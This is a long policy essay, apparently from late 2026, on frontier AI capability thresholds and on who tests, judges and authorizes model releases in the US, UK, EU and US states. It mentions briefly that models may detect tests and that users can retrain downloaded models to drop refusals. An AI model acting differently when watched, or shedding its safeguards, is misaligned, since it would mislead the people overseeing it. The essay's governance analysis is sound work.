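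The formula simplifies real decisions by assuming that restrictions fully prevent the harm, that there are only two options, and that somebody can estimate both costs. In practice, a developer can also run more tests or limit access for a few weeks. A short pause usually costs much less than never releasing a model, so it makes sense at a lower probability. That is a good reason to act on "cannot rule out", as OpenAI did in August, and to require more evidence for lasting restrictions. OpenAI gave no probability in its August 7 or September 1 announcement, so outsiders cannot tell what thresholds it used.

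### A score fixed in advance

A developer or government could avoid much of this argument by choosing a test before anyone has built the model, along with a cutoff score above which a model counts as over the threshold. Someone would still have to weigh the two kinds of error when choosing the cutoff, but there would be no finished product yet to create pressure for a convenient answer. Testers could then apply the rule quickly, and outsiders could check the result if the test and cutoff were public. They can't do this with the US government's cyber threshold because it is classified.

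Anthropic's experience supports this argument. Its CB-2 threshold originally referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* explains that the company changed this to require that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, and called the change a clarification. In April 2026 Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for AI research, and said that this did not significantly alter the policy either. The changes may well have made the thresholds easier to apply. But the new CB-2 wording also seems harder for a model to meet, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much harder, as they could if the threshold were a score that had been raised from 60 to 70.

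OpenAI's framework already gives each automated test an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Astra's biology results show how much judgment is still needed. One test has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and a threshold of 80 percent. Astra answered 63 percent correctly, but it had refused some questions because of its safety training, and when OpenAI counted those refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. Whether Astra crossed the threshold therefore depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. Counting them as correct is the cautious choice, since someone might find a way around the refusals, but it probably gives the model credit for some questions it would have gotten wrong.

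Astra passed the thresholds on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, and OpenAI treated it as High. A rule requiring all four would have given the opposite result. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four other tests, in which models predict, for example, how a mutation changes a human protein. It acknowledged that setting thresholds for three of them was difficult, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. None of these tasks involves making a weapon. A low score suggests that a model lacks some of the skills needed to do that, but nobody knows exactly which score corresponds to a dangerous ability.

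Fixed scores also go out of date quickly. OpenAI stopped using its older tests for the High level in cybersecurity because models had become too good at them. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6, according to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on an online forum. In one task, the threshold was a 100-fold increase in a program's speed, and the model achieved a 427-fold increase in one setup. Anthropic still judged the model to be below its threshold for autonomous AI research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees. The company may have been right, since a model can be excellent at speeding up programs and poor at planning research. But a developer that sets aside a threshold after seeing the result, and asks its own staff instead, loses the main advantage of fixing the threshold in advance.

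A fixed score works best as a trigger for temporary precautions. If a model scores above it, the developer can restrict access while experts examine the evidence, and a false alarm causes a delay of a few weeks. A score below the line is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have brought out the model's full ability or the tasks may have missed the skill that matters.

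## Who tests and who decides for frontier AI models today?

OpenAI wrote its own Critical threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and then released the model. No American law required the company to ask permission. The US government also tests frontier models. In June 2026 it blocked two of them for more than two weeks, but its testers seem to have had little influence over that decision.

### The testing center inside NIST

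The US testing center dates from the Biden administration, when leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The Trump administration named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

The center tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, including Google, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of those three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The center has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on models at OpenAI. It produces evidence and can offer an opinion on what it means, but no statute sets out the center's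 duties, and nobody in government or at a developer has to act on its findings.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, giving a larger role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own secrets. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that he had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation.

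The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the NSA's director determine how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST has a consulting role in the wider program, but the director isn't required to consult it on this threshold, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

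The order names the NSA director to set the threshold but is less clear about who judges whether an individual model crosses it. It says only that developers can work with "the Federal Government" to find out. The NSA will probably make that judgment too, because the tests are classified and few other agencies could run them.

A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organizations that could use such models to strengthen their defenses. The 30 days come before this limited release, so the public may wait longer. The order covers only cyber abilities, so a model would not qualify just because it could help someone build a biological weapon.

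Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model. But this disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of them.

### The June export controls

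On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Export controls limit who may receive a technology abroad, and can also cover foreign citizens inside the United States. A company that sells access to a model over the internet can't easily separate those users from everyone else, so the models went offline. The department lifted the controls on June 30, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

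Commerce formally made the decision, but Transformer describes it as the result of a struggle among people with access to the president. They included David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence, even though his department issued the controls. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models only days before the model went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, later held technical meetings with Anthropic. But Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access.

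This account depends partly on unnamed sources, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. Transformer also cites some evidence that readers can check. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence of the American tests' quality, because their results may have been kept secret, but it fits the claim that the tests did not matter much.

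The government's motives for restricting Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are also hard to separate. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the lawsuits that followed had mixed results. Officials may have had good security reasons for the restrictions, but without a published finding, outsiders can't tell how much the decision was based on the models' abilities and how much on the dispute.

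On June 26, two weeks after the controls, OpenAI said it was restricting the release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. The administration did not order the restriction, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a rival. Hours after OpenAI's statement, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) calls this vetting unprecedented. The administration later approved GPT-5.6 for wider release.

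Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The description suits the events of June, when companies waited for officials to tell them what they could release and to whom. But unlike a drug company applying to the FDA, Anthropic and OpenAI had no published standard to meet.

### A framework the public can't read

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary program. The White House announced in early August that it had met the deadline, but it did not release the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the framework itself is not. The Croatian news site tportal reports in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that an official told Axios the administration would not necessarily publish the framework just because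 it was unclassified.

It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because developers could train on published tests, as they could on NIST's face recognition photos if those were published, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But it seems harder to misuse a description of the procedure, such as who makes the finding, how long it takes and what a company can do if it disagrees.

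OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on a draft of the unpublished AI review framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Those developers have a particular reason to want the details, because once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't limit the model to trusted partners or take it back. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reports that two Democratic senators asked officials in October how much industry had influenced it.

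Outsiders also can't see how the program works in practice. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results, or even confirm that it took place, according to CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive". The NSA wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*), but its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. A bill introduced in November would make NSA reviews mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

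### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models follow human intentions. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

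The companies met with administration officials on December 3 and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is supposed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will check that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

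Each company will hire its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before researchers changed the system, and nobody has announced a plan to repeat the auditors' measurements. Some companies may choose demanding auditors to protect their reputations, but outside evaluators told NPR that they already have a lopsided relationship with the developers they assess and that no uniform rules govern their work. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, said that test results also become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a group of agents working together.

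The accord also leaves open how it will be enforced. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

### Who do the American testers answer to?

CAISI, a seemingly natural choice to check on the companies, has been losing leaders and visibility. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

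In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. The center can still share results privately with developers and officials, so its tests may improve some models. But a laboratory that can't publish loses its main way of influencing anyone else. NHTSA's crash ratings, for example, work only because buyers can see them.

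In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, because the June controls suggest that testers outside the president's circle had little say, but a tester who depends on that circle may find it harder to report unwelcome findings.

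Security officials have taken on more of the work. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. This gives the government access to people who understand real attacks and can read classified evidence. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. An agency that gets early access to a powerful hacking model may want to use it as well as judge whether it is dangerous.

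A statement on December 2 gives a rare look at how these agencies handle a finding. Developers had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director examined the problem with the companies involved and concluded that it posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not name the affected systems. Naming them might have helped attackers, but without the names, banks and other users have to rely on the agencies' assessment.

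### Britain tests but does not regulate

UK AISI has a much larger budget than its American counterpart, CAISI, and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer includes part of a $10 million loan, so it counts about $15 million for 2026, and it says AISI gets almost six times as much. Either comparison puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

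AISI belongs to the government's science and technology department. It studies what frontier models can do, looks for ways around their safeguards and publishes many of its results. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't fine them, delay a release or order them to fix anything. Its part in the five jobs is to produce evidence and give its own view of what that evidence means.

AISI's influence comes from being useful to developers and the rest of government. When its testers find a way to trick a model into giving dangerous help, the developer can fix the weakness before release and usually wants to. AISI also works with other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Ministers and regulators may use whatever powers they have to act on what AISI learns.

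AISI's access to models depends on companies based in another country. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It apparently doesn't stop all sharing, since Altman spoke in September of working closely with the institutes in both countries. But a future American administration could probably cut off AISI's access more easily than the British government could restore it.

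### The European Union can fine a developer

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the only one of these national or EU-wide arrangements that imposes legal duties on frontier developers. It applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers can estimate this for most language models with a simple formula:

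training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the tokens counted here are those in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

This threshold is easier to apply than one based on dangerous abilities. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and nobody has to argue about elicitation or whether a model detected a test. But the threshold measures the computation used in training, not the model's abilities. As training methods improve, developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations, so a model below the threshold today may be more dangerous than one above it two years ago.

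The law lets the European Commission change the threshold and classify a model below it as having systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission decides.

A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk group, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission may then demand documents from the developer, test the model itself or hire outside experts to do so. The panel can't order these steps. It has less power than the EMA's drug committee, because the law doesn't require its opinion before a model goes on sale.

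The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million.

The EU does not require premarket approval for these models. A developer tests its own model, assesses and reduces the risks, and reports serious incidents, much as a carmaker in the United States certifies its own cars and answers to NHTSA afterwards. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law define their own levels of risk and explain which they find acceptable. Developers therefore largely decide which abilities are too dangerous to release, even in the EU, where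 the law sets the threshold for who must follow the rules.

The Commission also combines jobs that the EU keeps apart for drugs and food. It classifies a model, investigates it and punishes the developer, while the independent scientists can only warn and advise. This lets it act without waiting for a scientific agency to finish a long review. But no outside body has to publish a full assessment first, so a court or the public may have less to compare the Commission's decision with than in the Orphacol case.

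### What may auditors decide under state laws?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and must explain them in the framework. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as breaking the company's own published rules or making a false statement about its risks.

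New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Neither law requires an outside audit. Under both, the developer judges its own model, and the state checks whether the company kept its promises.

Two other California bills would give outside auditors a more formal role. The first draft of SB 813, from 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but it would help a company defend itself in a lawsuit over an injury its model caused. The auditor would decide whether the model met the standard, but that decision would not be an authorization. The attorney general would have roughly the role that OSHA has toward UL and its competitors.

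AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would create a state register of AI auditors, set rules for their conduct and let people report misconduct. This resembles accreditation more than certification, though joining a register is a much weaker test of competence than OSHA's audits. The bill would not let auditors approve or block a model.

According to Transformer, a draft federal bill would require frontier developers to hire a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

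### Developers still do most of the work

In all these places, outside testers usually examine a model only if its developer invites them. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing and fixing, after which the developer decides whether to go ahead.

Companies sometimes restrict their own products without being ordered to. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defenses before more people could use it. Two months later, Trump's order described a similar early release to trusted partners.

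Developers are also uncomfortable with this arrangement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September hurt its competitive position. The problem is real, although OpenAI also has an interest in binding its competitors. If companies write their own rules, a cautious one loses customers to a careless one, and the public can't easily compare the rules because each company defines its thresholds differently.

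The table shows who does each job for frontier models as of early December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | Sets the threshold | Produces the evidence | Judges it | Authorizes | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | NSA director, for cyber abilities only; developers for the rest | Developers; CAISSI and the NSA, if developers cooperate | Developers; for covered models, the government, probably the NSA | Nobody by law; White House and Commerce officials did so in practice in June | Nobody under the order or the accord; Commerce has export controls |
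| United Kingdom | Developers | Developers; AISI, if they cooperate | Developers; AISI gives its own view | Nobody | Nobody, for frontier models as such |
| European Union | The AI Act and the Commission, for systemic risk; developers for particular abilities | Developers; the Commission can run or order tests | Developers first; then the Commission, with alerts from the scientific panel | Nobody | Commission |
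| California and New York | Developers, who must publish their rules | Developers | Developers | Nobody | The states, mainly over broken promises and missing reports |

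## Which of these models fits AI capability decisions?

No American law requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model, but people have proposed one for years, often under the name "FDA for AI". In 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called such ideas a recipe for stagnation, according to the AI Now Institute's collection of views on the subject.

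Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, has also considered whether the agency's method could work for AI. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists the conditions the method depends on and compares them with conditions in the AI industry.

### What approval regulation assumes

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. A rule that requires testing but gives nobody a veto does not qualify.

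Testing and the veto strengthen each other. A drug company follows the FDA's instructions for a trial because it can't sell the drug otherwise. It also tests more than it would choose to, since the agency demands stronger evidence. And because the company will seek approval for other drugs later, it has reason to keep the agency's trust. That incentive should be strong for AI developers, who release new models every few months.

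The other conditions are harder to meet:

| What approval regulation needs | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definable product | A molecule, for a stated use | A model whose abilities change with its tools, helper agents and later training |
| Known companies | Sponsors that register with the FDA | A few large developers, but many companies that adapt or deploy their models |
| Measurable risk | Familiar harms such as liver damage, counted in many patients | Rare or unprecedented harms, inferred from laboratory tasks |
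| Testing the regulator can see | The FDA reviews plans for human trials before they start | Developers choose most tests; outsiders usually need an invitation |
| An enforceable ban | Doctors and insurers help keep unapproved drugs out of use | Large training runs are hard to hide, but internal use is easy to hide |

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are measuring the risk and enforcing the rules. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a large enough fall in house prices. AI testers can likewise miss a danger that nobody has imagined.

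This objection is strong against any general finding that a model is safe, but weaker against a narrow finding, such as whether a model can break into a hardened browser. Since 2024, testers have gathered direct evidence on such questions, as OpenAI did with Astra. The condition that risk be measurable is therefore more realistic for hacking than for novel biological weapons, where testers can't carry out the attack.

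Enforcement is difficult even for established regulators. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. Bank regulators see far more of what companies do, but they rely on a large workforce that has no equivalent in AI. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation for AI. A 1906 law let the federal government remove bad drugs from sale but gave it no veto over new ones, and the modern approval system took decades to develop. Lighter rules could let AI regulators learn in the same way, but Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe harms might happen first and be hard to recover from.

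### Internal use, updates and open weights

An AI model can do harm before its release, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, because thieves may copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or the developer may use it internally. OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra weeks before releasing it, which suggests that checking a model only at release would be too late.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, would require approval before training and again before deployment. A developer would need authorization to train a model with more than a set amount of computing, based partly on the developer's security and the abilities it expects the model to have. During training, the regulator would list requirements, and the developer would plan tests to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would then repeat a sample of those tests with full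 access to the model. If satisfied, it would state exactly how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment would be illegal.

The plan rates 12 obstacles and calls five of them "deep", meaning that approval can't succeed without much more work on them. Four of these are secret internal use, swapping an approved model for a different one, writing a complete list of requirements, and proving that a model meets them. The last two tasks make up most of an approval, so rating them as deep is a serious concession. Secret training is not rated as deep, since few data centers could handle it.

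The plan borrows mainly from the FAA's approval of airplane designs, and cites American commercial aviation's record of only two deaths from 2010 until the plan was written. That count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

Under the plan, a developer that retrains a released model to fix a safety flaw would notify the regulator and, if the change was significant, repeat some tests while people kept using the model. This is sensible for small repairs, because waiting for a new approval would leave the flaw in place. But a developer can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or more helper agents, so the approval would have to limit those changes too.

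The case for requiring approval before release is unusually strong for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and nobody can recall the copies. Approval would also be harder to get, because users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The regulator would therefore have to judge what the model can do without its safeguards. A model as capable as Astra would probably fail that test even if its hosted version were approved.

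### The case for approval before release

The AI Now Institute neither endorses nor opposes a new AI agency, but it thinks approval before sale may be the most powerful point at which to regulate. American regulators now often act only after a journalist, researcher or whistleblower has found a problem. The institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that requiring approval would make companies prove their claims and document their work. A speaker on Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* adds that the FDA built its expertise by dealing with companies at the approval stage. An AI regulator could learn the same way, whereas an agency that waits for complaints learns mostly about failures.

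The institute also wants evidence that AI products work, because weighing benefits against risks requires knowing the benefits. Such evidence is easier to produce for a particular use, such as screening job applicants, than for a general-purpose model with unknown uses. The institute therefore thinks FDA-style review suits applications better than the models they are built on. For those models, it recommends at least requiring good documentation, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

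The argument for regulating AI by application is persuasive for hiring software or medical tools. It doesn't help much with hacking, because an attacker can bypass approved applications and use the underlying model directly. Regulators could divide the work, with existing agencies reviewing applications in their own fields and a separate approval process covering a few dangerous abilities of the models themselves.

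### The case against

In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs must be. In May the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published Daniel Castro's response, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. Castro objects that AI models are information products, closer to speech than to drugs, and that the United States has long rejected government approval of speech before publication.

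The AI Now Institute offers a partial answer by suggesting controls on the sale of AI products, not their marketing. In a 2000 case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech but that judges may also consider what the code does. A rule about a model's ability to break into computers would therefore be easier to defend than one about the opinions in its output.

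Castro also warns about delay, noting that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. An AI law could set a deadline of a few weeks, though the regulator would need enough staff to meet it. Congress would have to decide whether a model may go on sale if reviewers miss the deadline, as drugs could until 1962.

Castro's next objection is political. He thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department would have looked very different if the government could easily have blocked the company's models. The June export controls support his fear, but they also show that officials could block models without a licensing law. A law could at least require a published standard and written reasons, which the June decisions lacked. But it could not guarantee a licensing agency's independence, because after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably fire the agency's head over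 a single decision.

American rules also wouldn't stop foreign developers from releasing powerful models for anyone to download. But if American companies develop a dangerous capability first, delaying its release even briefly gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Castro rightly points out that much of the danger comes from badly secured software, but repairing it takes time. The argument for delay gets weaker as foreign models catch up.

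Approval can also keep new companies out of a market, and the AI Now Institute acknowledges that the FDA's requirements hinder competition. *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem because small developers would fall below its computing threshold. But it reports that a model from late 2023 with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. As training improves, the regulator would have to lower the threshold and review smaller companies, or leave some dangerous models unreviewed.

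### Separate opinions and decisions

Under an arrangement like the EU's for drugs, one body would assess a model and another would decide what to do about it. The evaluators would have to explain their findings well enough for others to check them, and the deciding body would have to give reasons if it disagreed. In Britain, UK AISI assesses models, but no body has the job of deciding what to do about them. In the EU, the Commission can decide, but it isn't required to get a full scientific opinion first.

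The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes outside assessors for the NSA's secret cyber reviews. According to the paper, Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order is less explicit about the director's power to decide which models cross the threshold, but the concern is reasonable either way.

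Under the plan, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and would not depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the order's "trusted partners".

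These assessors would be independent of the companies but less independent of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centers would review the work of an agency that belongs to one of their main customers. Their opinions would probably be classified, so the public couldn't compare them with the decision, as a court did in the Orphacol case. But an inspector general or a congressional committee could examine the written opinions later. The Defense Department could try this without waiting for Congress to create a new agency.

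### Self-certification with later checks

NHTSA's system depends on tests that any competent laboratory can repeat. Some AI tests are nearly that repeatable, such as checking whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. The results of others depend heavily on the testers' choices, as METR's three time horizons for one model showed. The checks would also need some tests that developers couldn't train on.

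NHTSA buys the cars it tests from dealers, but a government tester of AI couldn't rely on the public version of a model alone. That version may refuse dangerous requests, so testers would also need one with fewer safeguards, which only the developer can supply. The government would then need a quick way to restrict a model that failed. The June controls showed how fast hosted models can go offline, but the government can't shut off copies that people have already downloaded.

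Much of a self-certification system already exists for AI, since developers test their own models and the EU can investigate afterwards. The United States lacks common standards for the tests and an agency with clear authority to order a recall. Self-certification would suit faults that a recall can limit, such as an update that makes a model give worse medical advice. It is a poor fit for an ability that could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, because people could die before anyone knew the model needed a recall.

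### Licensed auditors

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would apply its strictest rules to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed auditor every six months to check that the developer was following it.

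According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm would have to come from a model helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Companies would share this definition of the harm, but they would still choose the thresholds and tests in their own plans.

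The auditors would have full access to a company's records, staff and systems, far more than most outside testers get today. A company that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), developers would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

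For audits to be reliable, two auditors examining the same company should reach similar conclusions, and someone should repeat part of their work. The Gujarat experiment suggests that licensing auditors isn't enough to ensure this. Under the draft, companies hire their own auditors, but Congress could amend it so that the government assigns auditors and pays them from a common fund.

The schedule also limits what auditors can do. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the leading model would change three or four times between audits. Auditors could check whether a company follows its testing procedures, but many models would be on sale before an auditor arrived. The developer would also not need the auditor's approval to release a model. It would only have to disclose beforehand what risks it assessed, what it found and what it did in response.

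### A measurement institute alone

Castro would rather give the US testing center more money to evaluate models and develop safeguards. He thinks developers cooperate more readily with a partner than with a regulator that can punish them. The center already tests models, but it can't publish its assessments. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* also notes that Congress has never formally authorized the center.

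The June draft would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, about ten times its present budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish the center, but would protect the center's findings only if the statute also required their publication.

Measurement alone works best when the people who read the results have a reason to act on them, as car buyers do with crash ratings. A company choosing an AI model has less reason to care whether it could help a stranger attack a hospital. Insurers, banks and government buyers might demand better results, but today they often can't compare models because developers use different tests, a problem that a well-funded center could fix.

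The draft would also have the center certify the private auditors, according to Tech Times. Developers might then share less with the center's testers, especially if a test result could lead to a penalty. NIST already combines voluntary tests of face recognition with binding decisions on encryption for federal buyers, so one agency can do both kinds of work, though separate offices would still help.

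### The bills in Congress

In exchange for the new federal rules, the June draft would impose a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. The audit and disclosure requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the block on state laws was opposed by the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of labor unions, and by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

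The draft was later split into 11 bills so that different House committees could consider them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bills assigned to the House Science Committee had cleared it, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The audit rules are in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on it in November and said the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December.

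Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what AI legislation will look like under the new majorities. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject under their own committees.
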